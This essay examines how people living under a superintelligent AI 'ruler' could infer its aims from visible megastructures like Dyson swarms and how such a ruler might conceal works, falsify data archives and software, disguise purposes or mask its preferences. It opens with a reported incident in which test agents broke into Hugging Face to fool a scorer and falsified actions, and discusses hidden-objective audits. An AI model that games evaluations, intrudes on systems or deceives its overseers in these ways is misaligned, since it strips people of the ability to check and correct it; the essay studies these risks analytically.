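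The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much more investigators can learn when they have access. OpenAI had been testing its agents on a set of hacking tasks, and hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that they did so to steal solutions to the tasks. That explanation was natural, since students who break into a teacher's office before an exam usually want the answers.

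Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting to share messages, the agents had found a general way to work out the answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had got each answer and fail them for cheating. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an online post about the incident, describes the same change of mind, from assuming that the agents were after the answer keys to learning from their records that they were not.

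The agents were wrong about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understood from OpenAI that it had never switched on the check the agents feared, so the agents could have just handed in the answers. An observer who knew this and assumed the agents did too would have found the attack pointless. To understand it, the investigators had to know what the agents believed, which they learned from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' private reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared.

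Even this evidence had weaknesses. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they left much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes. These reading agents ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had misled them. The conclusion about the motive is plausible and much better supported than a guess from the break-in alone, but the investigators say only that the attack "seemed" to have this motive.

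OpenAI chose to share the transcripts, but a ruler would not have to, and people could not easily check whether it had shared everything.

### Gifts the ruler cannot take back

A ruler that lets people run a habitat can change its mind later. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar problem with dividing resources between humans and digital minds. A fair division is easy to describe, but one side may later become strong enough to ignore it. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. This would protect people well if it worked, but it would be evidence of the ruler's aims only to the extent that people knew what those minds wanted.

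An irreversible transfer would be better evidence, because the ruler would lose control of whatever it gave away. A steward that trusted people might gladly accept this, but a keeper would lose the people it was keeping. If, for example, the chance of such a transfer were 0.2 under a steward and 0.002 under a keeper, seeing one would multiply the odds that the ruler was a steward rather than a keeper by 100.

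A ruler with final power can take back almost anything nearby. A legal title to Mars means little if the ruler can send an army there. Distance might protect people better than a title. If they left in the fastest possible ships, nothing the ruler sent after them would catch up while they kept going. They could eventually settle in galaxies that the expansion of the universe had put beyond its reach. They would still have to be sure that the ruler had not hidden a copy of itself on board.

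A steward might refuse to let people leave, because those beyond its protection could build terrible weapons, or create digital minds and torture them, and it could never help. A keeper might let some people leave, since one that needed a million people for its research could let nearly everyone else go. It would be much harder to explain why a keeper let everyone leave who wanted to, including the people it had studied longest.

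## What could people on Earth see of the construction?

People can judge a ruler by its projects only if they can see them. The largest projects would be hard to miss, because machines that run on a star's light must release nearly all of that energy, usually as heat.

### Why a swarm glows

An electric car turns electricity into motion, which friction and the brakes then turn into heat. Factories, computers and living bodies also eventually turn the energy they use into heat. The ruler could store only a very small share of the energy a star supplies, because a swarm that stored all the energy it collected would soon destroy itself. In his 2020 review, Wright points out that in less than 1,000 years the Sun produces enough energy to throw every atom of Jupiter out of the solar system.

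Suppose a swarm is so dense that it acts as a complete shell at Earth's distance from the Sun, and that it radiates only outwards. An ideal radiator emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The shell settles at the temperature where it emits as much power as the Sun supplies:

4πR²σT⁴ = L

Each square metre of a shell around the Sun at Earth's distance has to emit the 1,361 watts of sunlight that fall on it, so the shell's temperature is about 394 K, or 121 °C. A surface this hot glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 7.4 micrometres, which is infrared light that people cannot see.

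A smaller shell emits the same power from less surface, so it is hotter. At Mercury's distance it would reach about 633 K and glow most strongly near 4.6 micrometres.

A more efficient swarm gives off just as much heat, because efficiency here means the share of the energy that does something useful before it turns into heat. This share is at most 1 − T/T\*, where T is the temperature of the swarm and T\* is that of the Sun's surface, 5,772 K. For the shell at Earth's distance, the limit is 93 per cent. A more efficient swarm has to be larger and colder, so it emits its heat at longer wavelengths. Wright calculates that a shell of the same thickness with an efficiency of 99 per cent would take 2.4 times as much material as there is in the Sun.

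Builders would therefore probably settle for a warm swarm. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds that halving the unused energy takes sixteen times as much material. Builders with little material would do best to put it as close to the star as their machines could survive, where it might glow in the near infrared or even in visible light. The heat would be much weaker if the energy left the swarm in another form, such as a radio beam. This might appeal to a secretive ruler, since a shell at Earth's distance that sent away as much energy as possible would cool to about 160 K and emit only about 3 per cent of the Sun's output as heat.

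### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. Its timetable illustrates what might be possible and is not a forecast, because Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation with a star's energy could easily settle other galaxies. The mirrors would use half of Mercury's mass, sit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, and concentrate sunlight on engines or solar cells. That mass would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

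The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight collected reaches the planet as usable energy, and that a tenth of that goes into launching material into space. They also assume that half of the material is suitable for collectors, and that turning that half into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years.

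A rough calculation shows why construction could go so quickly. Launching a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules, so in five years one square kilometre of collectors could launch the material for about 680 more square kilometres. After five rounds, or 25 years, the collectors would cover only about 0.3 per cent of a sphere around the Sun, and people watching from Earth might think that very little was happening. A sixth round would be enough to cover the rest. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that construction would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving Mercury in the last four years.

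However, the timetable is probably too fast, because Mercury would overheat. Lifting all of its material out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If just 1 per cent of that amount were released as heat on the planet during the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 2,400 K to radiate it away, which is well above iron's melting point. The actual heat could be far greater, since Armstrong and Sandberg allow nine-tenths of the energy for processing and losses. They acknowledge that cooling the core might be a problem. Unless a ruler did most of the processing in space or spread the work over a century or more, people would see Mercury shine far more brightly than it does now.

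### What people would notice from Earth

A swarm that surrounded the Sun evenly would dim it for everyone, including people on Earth. They would need instruments to notice a loss of 0.3 per cent, though it would stand out from the Sun's usual variation of about 0.1 per cent over its eleven-year cycle. Once the swarm was complete, the daytime sky would be dark. Earth would still receive about as much energy as before, because the swarm would absorb sunlight and give off the same energy as infrared, which crops can't use to grow.

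A ruler that wanted people to have sunlight would have to leave a gap in the swarm. If the swarm were at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the gap would need to be about 860,000 kilometres across for people everywhere on the day side of Earth to see the whole Sun. A gap that size would let out about 30,000 times as much light as reaches Earth. The ruler would give up far more sunlight than the share Yudkowsky calculated, unless it caught the extra light with collectors further out.

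Even with the gap, Earth could become too hot to live on. It would get its usual sunlight, plus about as much energy again in heat from the rest of the swarm. If nothing else changed, this would raise Earth's average temperature by roughly 50 °C. To prevent this, the ruler would have to shade Earth from the swarm or point the radiators elsewhere. If the swarm were complete and Earth's climate were still pleasant, people could conclude that the ruler was making an effort to keep them alive, as either a steward or a keeper would.

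| Change | What people would need to notice it |
|---|---|
| Mercury disappears from the twilight sky | The naked eye |
| Sunlight falls by 0.3 per cent | Precise light meters |
| Sunlight falls by half | Solar panels or failing crops |
| The swarm's heat warms Earth | Thermometers |
| The swarm's temperature | An infrared telescope, preferably in space |
| The shape of a single collector | A very large telescope, and a collector several kilometres across |

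The first and last rows differ greatly in what they could reveal about the ruler's aims. Anyone could learn that Mercury was gone, but even a ten-metre telescope with perfect optics could not show details smaller than about 6 kilometres on the nearest part of the swarm.

### Searches around other stars

If the ruler also built swarms around other stars, people would have to look for them much as astronomers now look for alien ones. In the 2015 G-HAT survey, for example, Griffith and colleagues searched for whole galaxies full of swarms using data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the entire sky in infrared. Wright reports that neither this survey nor similar ones found any particularly good candidates.

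Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University, looks for swarms around stars in our galaxy. *Project Hephaistos I. Upper limits on partial Dyson spheres* (2022) used data on more than 100 million stars to set an upper limit on how common swarms could be. The limit depends on how hot and how distant the swarms are and on how much light they catch. Under the strictest limit, at most about one star in 100,000 has a swarm.

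Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, then looked for individual candidates within about 980 light years. They compared the stars' brightness in visible and infrared light with 220,745 models of stars partly covered by swarms, and tried to exclude every star whose extra heat had an ordinary explanation.

| Test the stars had to pass | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within 980 light years | About 5 million |
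| Detected at 12 and 22 micrometres | About 320,000 |
| Brightness close to one of the models | 11,243 |
| Not in a cloud of dust and gas | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, flickering or unreliable data | 5,137 |
| Strong infrared signal | 368 |
| No visible problem in the images | 7 |

Of the last 368 stars, 328 failed because their light overlapped with another object's. Seven passed, and all of them appeared to be M dwarfs, which are small, dim stars. Any swarms around them would catch between 3 and 16 per cent of the starlight. Suazo and colleagues emphasise that it is essentially impossible to prove the existence of a Dyson sphere from brightness measurements alone. Their model of a swarm is mathematically identical to a standard model of a thin disc of warm dust. They also note that they could have thrown out swarms with very large parts when they rejected stars that flicker.

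WISE's images are so blurred that a star and a distant galaxy almost directly behind it can look like a single object. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to three of the seven stars, labelled A, B and G, and argue that much of the infrared light comes from dusty galaxies in the background. Suazo and colleagues had estimated that about two of their candidates could be such coincidences, but Ren and colleagues think these galaxies are common enough to explain all seven. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) presents sharper radio images of the source near G.

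The most recent check, *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), covers nine candidates, including three that were not among the original seven. It compares each star's expected position when WISE observed it with the position of the infrared source, and looks for background objects in older images. It finds significant evidence of contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Only D and I show no obvious sign of contamination, but they could still have a faint galaxy behind them, and the paper calls for new observations to find out.

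These surveys would probably miss a swarm that had just begun to grow. But people looking for a ruler's swarms would have an advantage over astronomers looking for aliens, because they would already know a builder existed. If they had seen probes leave for a star that later began to glow in the infrared, a dusty galaxy would be a much less likely explanation.

### Old news

Light from other stars also takes years to arrive. A probe travelling at half the speed of light reaches a star 10 light years away after 20 years, and the light from its arrival takes another 10 years to reach Earth. People on Earth see the arrival d/v + d years after launch, where d is the distance in light years and v is the probe's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg consider three probe speeds, which would give the following delays.

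| Speed of the probe | Arrival seen at 10 light years | Arrival seen at 25,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the speed of light | 30 years | 75,000 years |
| 80% | 22.5 years | 56,250 years |
| 99% | 20.1 years | About 50,250 years |

People on Earth would see the swarm even later. If building it took as long as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, the ruler would finish a swarm 10 light years away in year 51, and people on Earth would see it finished in year 61. Someone who lived for 80 years after the first launch could see probes travelling at half the speed of light reach stars up to about 27 light years away. Nearly all of the galaxy would look untouched throughout that person's life, whatever the ruler had planned for it.

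The launch might be easy to overlook. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that sending fusion-powered probes to every galaxy they could reach at 80 per cent of the speed of light would take about six hours of the swarm's total output. The ruler could decide the future of hundreds of millions of galaxies in that time, while people spent decades studying the much larger amount of energy it used at home.

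### What heat cannot reveal

Suppose people had measured the swarm's heat perfectly. They would know how much power it used, but a kilowatt heater and a kilowatt computer warm a room equally. For computers, physics sets a minimum amount of heat. According to a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information at temperature T gives off at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. From this bound, Wright calculates that a shell at Earth's distance could perform about 10⁴⁷ logical operations per second.

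That figure only limits how much the ruler could be computing. Less efficient computers would do fewer operations with the same energy. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing most of their information, might do more, although Wright notes that they would still have to erase some to correct errors. More importantly, the bound is the same for every bit, whether it belongs to a mathematical proof or to a happy mind, so the heat would not show which one the ruler was computing.

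Even the physical design would be hard to work out from a distance. Wright's model of a star and its shell has eleven unknown quantities, but observers could measure at most six things about the system. The unknowns include the shell's radius and how well it reflects light, but not the builder's purpose.

The swarm's temperature might give a small clue to its purpose. In Wright's 2023 calculations, the best distance from the star for a swarm of computers is about 70 per cent of the radius of a solid shell with the same area, compared with about 40 per cent for a swarm doing other kinds of work. The computers would therefore be about a quarter cooler. People could use this clue only if they knew how much material the ruler had used and assumed that it had chosen the most efficient distance.

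Several layers at different temperatures could be another clue. Wright finds that extra layers can help a swarm that supports living things, because the outer layers can reuse heat from the inner ones. Extra layers give no advantage to computers that work at Landauer's bound, but they could help less efficient computers. A complete outer layer would also hide the heat of everything inside it.

Dyson suggested looking for irregular flickering of starlight through gaps in a swarm and for radio noise from its electrical machinery. These signs would help astronomers tell a swarm from dust, but people living under the ruler would already know the swarm was artificial. They might learn more from the shapes of its parts. Large, slowly spinning cylinders would suggest that something inside needed artificial gravity, which computers don't need.

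Chemical evidence could strengthen that conclusion. If a spectrometer, which separates light by wavelength, detected oxygen and water vapour leaking from the cylinders, people could be fairly confident that something was living there. But a steward and a keeper could both build homes with air and gravity, so neither the cylinders' shape nor the leaking oxygen would show whether the inhabitants were free to leave.

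## Could the construction be hidden, or the observations falsified?

To keep people ignorant of its works, a ruler could make the works hard to see, which takes matter and energy. It could also use almost no matter or energy to interfere with the telescopes, computers and records that people rely on to learn about the sky.

### Colder shells

The ruler can choose the temperature at which a swarm gives off its heat. A shell at Earth's distance from the Sun settles at 394 K, and a larger one is colder:

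R = (394 / T)²

Here R is the shell's radius as a multiple of Earth's distance from the Sun, and T is its temperature in kelvin.

| Temperature | Radius (Earth's distance = 1) | Surface (shell at Earth's distance = 1) | Wavelength of the strongest glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 394 K | 1 | 1 | 7.4 micrometres |
| 100 K | 16 | 240 | 29 micrometres |
| 50 K | 62 | 3,900 | 58 micrometres |
| 10 K | 1,600 | 2.4 million | 290 micrometres |
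| 3 K | 31,000 | 930 million | About 1 millimetre |

The last row allows for the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation from the early universe that fills space and keeps it at about 2.7 K. A shell at that temperature could not shed any heat.

Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, consider temperatures between 150 and 600 K reasonable, since a colder swarm needs far more surface for little extra efficiency. A ruler that wanted to hide might build a colder one anyway, but would need a great deal of material. If the 50 K shell were as thick as Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors, it would have more than twice Jupiter's mass. A shell made of a single layer of carbon atoms would have only about 1 per cent of the Moon's mass, but it would let nearly all visible light through.

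*Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki 2016) suggests that filling space with dust grains shaped like tiny antennas could catch light with much less material. Lacki imagines whole galaxies wrapped in such dust, less than about one degree warmer than the microwave background. Even these would be bright microwave sources, because a cold surface must be enormous to give off a galaxy's worth of power. Lacki searched a catalogue from the Planck space telescope and found no source with the right spectrum, which rules out wrapped galaxies like the Milky Way within about 2.3 billion light years.

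Cooling also makes a nearby swarm look bigger. A 50 K shell around a Sun-like star 10 light years away would appear about as wide in the sky as Jupiter. A far-infrared telescope would easily detect it, and anyone familiar with the star could see that it was missing.

A 50 K shell around the Sun would hide nothing inside it from people, because Earth would be inside it too. People would still get sunlight but could no longer see the stars. Such a shell would make sense only as a way to avoid notice by distant observers, and it would do that poorly.

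### Hiding from one direction

Every swarm has to give off waste heat, but the heat need not leave in every direction. If the ruler insulated the half of a shell that faced Earth and let the other half radiate, the radiating half would settle at about 470 K instead of 394 K. From Earth, the star would still seem to vanish unless the ruler also left a hole for its light. For a shell at Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, a hole as wide as the star would let out less than a hundred-thousandth of the light.

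*A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets* (Kipping and Teachey, 2016) describes a more modest trick of this kind in detail. Astronomers discover many planets by the small drop in a star's light when a planet passes in front of it. Earth blocks about 84 millionths of the Sun's light. A civilisation that knew who might be watching could aim a laser at them during the passage to replace the missing light. The laser would need very little power because its beam hardly spreads, whereas sunlight goes in all directions.

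| What the laser hides | Peak power |
|---|---|
| Earth's passage, from a survey like NASA's Kepler | About 30 megawatts |
| Earth's passage, at all wavelengths | About 250 megawatts |
| Only the oxygen and ozone in Earth's air | About 160 kilowatts |

The laser needed to hide from Kepler would have to run for about ten hours once a year. Hiding at all wavelengths is harder, since hiding from one of the James Webb Space Telescope's instruments would take about 6,000 lasers of different colours.

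Observers could still detect a cloaked planet in other ways. The planet's pull makes its star wobble, and the wobble shows in the star's spectrum. If observers found the wobble but never saw the planet pass in front of the star, they might suspect a cloak. They could also find the planet by imaging it directly. Kipping and Teachey conclude that the lasers might be more useful for attracting attention than for avoiding it.

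A ruler could use the same principle on a much larger scale. If a swarm 10 light years away caught half its star's light, the ruler could make the star look normal from Earth by beaming replacement light towards us. Covering everything within 50 astronomical units (AU, Earth's distance from the Sun) would take less than a billionth of the star's output. The hole in the shell would hide the swarm from an even wider region, so people would have to send a telescope several thousand AU sideways to see the star go dark. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has travelled about 170 AU since 1977.

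These last estimates rest on simple geometry, and nobody seems to have published a design. They suggest that people on Earth could not safely conclude much from an ordinary-looking star.

The Sun is harder to fake. If the ruler left a gap in the swarm only for Earth, the other planets would go dark, because they shine by reflected sunlight. The ruler could instead leave open a band reaching seven degrees either side of the plane of Earth's orbit, which would keep all the planets lit and let out about 12 per cent of the Sun's light. But a comet coming in from high above the plane would fade when it entered the swarm's shadow, and anyone with binoculars might notice.

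### Small works and quiet computers

Most of this effort would be unnecessary if the ruler's secret project were small. Jupiter gives off roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ watts of heat from its interior. Scientists know this figure only to within a few per cent, so people would probably not notice if machines inside the planet added 1 per cent. That extra heat would be about one part in 80 billion of the Sun's output, but 260 times humanity's present energy supply.

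A computer could do a great deal with even less. If a human mind needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, as Bostrom supposes, and each operation erases one bit, a computer that reached Landauer's bound at room temperature could run more than three trillion minds on a gigawatt. Today's computers are nowhere near that efficient, but a superintelligence might get much closer, and one large power station would then be enough to run hundreds of times as many minds as there are people alive.

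Reversible computing could further reduce the energy needed for computation, but it would not hide a swarm. A swarm that absorbs the same amount of sunlight gives off the same amount of heat, however efficient its computers are. Efficient computing therefore helps with concealment only if the ruler leaves most of the Sun's light uncollected.

Wright and colleagues mention a more exotic way to hide construction, in which machines would give off their waste heat as neutrinos. These particles pass through almost everything, so telescopes would see very little. Nobody knows how to build such machines.

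People could therefore hope to detect what the ruler does with most of the surplus, at least near the Sun, but not everything important. If the ruler kept humans for research, for example, people could easily miss the computers that analysed the results.

### Waiting as concealment

A ruler might also be hard to see because it is not doing much yet. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that advanced aliens may be aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, the background temperature will approach its final value of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule could then erase up to about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible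 would gather materials, shut down and wait.

The sleepers are inconspicuous because they use so little energy. The paper does not assume that they are trying to hide, and some of their precautions might still be visible. They could let the stars burn, since a typical star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light. But to keep matter out of black holes, they would have to prevent very heavy stars from forming, and astronomers would notice a shortage of bright blue stars. Moving a galaxy to avoid a collision could take as much power as 500 trillion Suns for a billion years.

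Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a dormant civilisation would gain nothing by waiting. The hypothesis assumes that a computer has to dump its disorder into the microwave background, which is cooling, but a civilisation could dump it somewhere else. For example, if it has a hot tank and a cold tank, heat flowing between them can drive an engine that erases memory and puts the disorder in the cold tank. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the tanks are from reaching the same temperature, whatever the temperature of the sky.

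The universe today is full of such differences. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting would make sense only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference within it. Until then, the cooling of the universe is a further reason to take over as much matter as possible. They say the same holds for other activities that need energy, such as galaxy-scale art projects. They acknowledge that their model leaves out features of a real expanding universe, which might undermine both sides' conclusions.

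If they are right, a ruler that wants to compute as much as possible has no reason to be idle, so people who see a ruler that appears idle should look for another explanation. It may have all it wants, it may be waiting for people to decide what to do with the planets, or it may be busy with something they can't see.

Leaving resources idle is evidence that a ruler doesn't want large visible results soon. Like other forms of restraint, it does little to distinguish a steward from a keeper. People could learn more by asking to use the idle resources. A ruler saving the outer planets for the distant future would refuse, while one with no use for them might agree.

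### From the sky to what people believe

Most people would learn about a swarm indirectly. A detector on a space telescope would turn infrared light into numbers, software would fit the numbers to a model, an archive would store them, and an astronomer would explain what they meant. A ruler could interfere at any stage, and altering the data could be much easier than hiding the swarm itself. Changing a number in an archive could take a fraction of a second, while cooling a swarm to 50 K might require twice the mass of Jupiter.

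Measurements of waste heat are especially easy to falsify because few instruments make them. Mid-infrared light is best studied from above the atmosphere, and *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2023) notes that only three space missions had surveyed the whole sky at these wavelengths. A ruler that controlled a few spacecraft and their archives would control most of the evidence.

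Visible light is a poor substitute for mid-infrared observations. Wright and colleagues describe a swarm that catches 15 per cent of a star's light and glows at 255 K. It makes the star several hundred times brighter in the mid-infrared but only 15 per cent dimmer in visible light. Suazo and colleagues report in a 2026 follow-up that some of the candidates from Project Hephaistos look like ordinary M dwarfs in visible light.

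Software that nobody has tampered with can also miss a swarm if it isn't set up to look for one. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) tests this by adding artificial waste heat to models of galaxies. When the fitting program has no category for waste heat, it adjusts other quantities to account for the extra light. The hardest case is a galaxy with warm dust around a central black hole, because the dust looks much like waste heat. Astronomers can separate the two by excluding the centre and examining the outskirts. A ruler could exploit this weakness without falsifying any archived data, by supplying software that lacks the waste-heat category.

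Falsified records would also weaken evidence that has nothing to do with swarms. In the earlier example, habitats that people could visit multiplied the odds of a steward by 8, because a steward would build them with probability 0.4 and a keeper with probability 0.05. Suppose people can't visit them and see only pictures. If a keeper would fake such pictures with probability 0.3, the chance of seeing them under a keeper rises to about 0.34, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

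### Asking an AI what the camera missed

In a story he posted online in 2021, Paul Christiano imagines people handing more and more of the economy to AI systems and judging them by whether their results look good. The world becomes too complicated for anyone to follow, so people depend on sensors and other AIs to warn them of trouble. Eventually the AIs control the sensors too, and the sensors continue to show that all is well after people have lost control.

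Later that year, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the technical problem behind this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the owners watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may know this has happened, and the owners want to train it to tell them.

Training could teach the AI to report what it believes about the diamond, or to report what a person watching the camera would believe. Both habits produce the same answer whenever the owners can check it, so rewarding correct answers does not favour honesty. This is the same unidentifiability problem as before, applied to what an AI says instead of what it wants.

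Researchers have had some success with easier versions of the problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a secret aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and its training data, and they all succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed.

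A ruler's subjects would be in the fourth team's position, but they would be questioning a far more capable system. Even investigators with good access have trouble. Wijk and colleagues, for example, could not be sure that their AI readers were honest. Researchers have yet to demonstrate a general method for getting the truth from a system that understands much more than its examiners. If they found one, people would have to build it in before the AI became their ruler, because afterwards they would need its permission.

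### Checks that people could make themselves

People could avoid some of these problems by using instruments simple enough to make and understand. According to Wright's review, Dyson advised astronomers to call an object artificial only if it looked abnormal "in at least two independent modes of observation". The same caution applies to concluding that nothing is there. A ruler that falsified one kind of evidence would have to make every other kind agree with it.

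| Check | Large changes it could catch | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Naked eye | A missing planet, missing stars or a much dimmer Sun | A false sky, or control over people's senses |
| Home-made telescope | Machines crossing the Sun, or changes to Jupiter's moons | A distant swarm that keeps its star looking normal |
| Old photographic plates | Stars that have vanished or clearly faded | Forged or stolen plates |
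| Many separate observers | Tampering at one observatory | Software or parts that they all share |

Harvard's observatory has roughly half a million glass plates of the night sky, the oldest from the 1880s. Someone who compared a plate with the sky through a telescope might notice that a star had faded by 15 per cent, though probably not by 1 per cent. The plates are harder to alter than a database, but people would have to check the glass itself, because a digital scan is as easy to alter as any other file.

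Adding observers helps only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler has a 90 per cent chance of corrupting each observer's equipment, independently of the others. The chance that it corrupts all 100 of them is then about 1 in 40,000. Suppose instead that they all use the same image software, and there is an even chance that the ruler has altered it. The chance that they are all deceived is then at least one half, however many of them there are. A hundred amateurs who grind their own lenses and compare drawings in person would therefore be better protected than a million people who rely on the same app.

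A ruler with enough resources could deceive even people who looked at the sky with the naked eye. A screen surrounding Earth at a distance of a million kilometres, as thick as Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors, would need less than a thousandth of the Moon's mass. The ruler could let real sunlight through and display an image of the stars on the rest of the screen. With a simple screen, people on opposite sides of Earth would see the stars in positions that differed by about 0.7 degrees, more than the width of the full Moon. To prevent this, the ruler would have to send a slightly different picture to each place on Earth, which seems well within the abilities of a superintelligence. It might find it easier to alter people's eyes or memories, in which case no instrument would help them.

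Inspectors looking for undeclared data centres face a milder version of this problem. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power also gives off a gigawatt of heat, so inspectors can search satellite images for power lines, cooling equipment and warm roofs. An owner can make this harder by splitting the computers between small sites or putting them beside a steelworks, and inspectors can't tell from the heat what the computers are doing. But they can use satellites and electricity records that the owner doesn't control, whereas a ruler's subjects might have neither.

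### What a discovery would prove

Finding a large structure that the ruler had hidden would not prove that people lived under a keeper, though many would think it did, on the grounds that honest rulers have nothing to hide. A steward could also have good reasons to hide one. It might fear a hostile civilisation and want the solar system to look uninhabited, or it might believe that people would be distressed to learn what it had built, such as weapons for a war that might never come.

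The way the ruler hid the structure could help show whether it was hiding from aliens or from people. A very cold shell is dimmer at the usual infrared wavelengths from every direction, but it is a poor way to deceive people who live inside it. A shield that faced only Earth would not hide the structure from aliens in other directions. People who found such a shield could conclude that it was meant to hide the structure from them, unless the ruler believed that its enemies lay in the same direction or could read Earth's records.

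Observers would also have to consider whether the ruler meant to hide anything. The galaxies Lacki describes are cold because that makes their use of starlight as efficient as possible, and a ruler might bury its computers in Jupiter for the raw materials or the shelter.

Sparing people distress is a harder excuse to test. A steward values freedom, so we might expect it to let people choose how much they know. It could announce that it had built something alarming and offer the details to anyone who asked, much as a doctor can ask a patient whether she wants to hear the prognosis. A flat denial would count more heavily against it. If a steward would hide a structure from Earth and deny it when asked with probability 0.02, and a keeper would do so with probability 0.2, discovering the lie would divide the odds of a steward by ten. The same structure behind an openly declared secret might leave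 the odds almost unchanged. (These figures are illustrative.)

A superintelligent ruler should also be good at hiding things, so if people discover a hidden structure, they need to explain why they were able to find it. The ruler may have made a mistake, or may not have cared enough to hide the structure well. It might also have wanted people to find it. The ruler could let them uncover a harmless secret, then apologise and open the site to visitors, and they might trust it more than if they had found nothing.

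## Could open construction be given a false purpose?

A ruler that wants to mislead people can let them see a structure and lie about its purpose. Such disguise is usually easier than concealing the structure, since a false explanation takes only a sentence.

The CIA used a disguise of this kind in 1974, when it tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor. It could not hide the huge ship it had built for the job, so it spread the story that the businessman Howard Hughes was using the ship to mine manganese from the seabed. A mining company would also have needed a large ship with heavy lifting gear. Journalists exposed the operation in 1975 through leaks, not by studying the ship.

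A disguise takes more resources the more the best structure for the ruler's real purpose differs from the best structure for the stated one. A power station may need no changes, since the same collectors could run hospitals or laboratories. A prison would be harder to pass off as a holiday resort, because guests would expect to be free to leave. A clever ruler would look for a false purpose that suits what it already wanted to build.

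### Choices that barely pass the test

When the ruler's real aim and its stated one call for different choices, it has to change its behaviour to hide the real one. Kunal Pattanayak, Vikram Krishnamurthy and Christopher Berry have worked out how much an agent loses by doing this when the observer uses Afriat's theorem, a test of whether some utility function fits a set of purchases. Their first paper on this, *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (2021), approaches the problem from the position of a radar whose aims an enemy is trying to infer.

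The method relies on a margin, which measures how far the agent's true utility function is from failing the test. If the margin is large, the true function fits the agent's choices comfortably, and the observer has good reason to believe in it. The agent therefore shifts its choices until the margin is small. As Krishnamurthy sets out the problem, the agent looks for the choices β that minimise

sum over k of [U(βₖ\*) − U(βₖ)]

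subject to its budget and to

margin(β) ≤ (1 − η) × margin(β\*)

Here βₖ\* is the agent's best choice on occasion k, and βₖ is the choice it makes instead. The number η sets the amount of masking, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as possible).

Suppose the shopper with £10 a week pays £1 a packet for tea and £2 for coffee, and the prices swap in the second week. Her utility is the square root of the tea she buys plus the square root of the coffee. If she can buy parts of a packet, she does best by buying 6⅔ packets of tea and 1⅔ of coffee in the first week, and the reverse in the second. Each basket would have cost £15 at the other week's prices, and the margin in this simplified version is the £5 by which that exceeds her budget.

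| Masking (η) | Tea and coffee in the first week | Margin | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6⅔ and 1⅔ | £5 | None |
| 0.5 | 5 and 2½ | £2.50 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 3⅓ and 3⅓ | £0 | 5.7% |

Halving the margin loses her only a quarter as much as removing it, because she starts from her best basket, where small changes make very little difference. With full masking, she buys the same basket in both weeks, just as someone who always wanted equal amounts of tea and coffee would. If she bought any more coffee in the first week and any more tea in the second, her choices would contradict each other.

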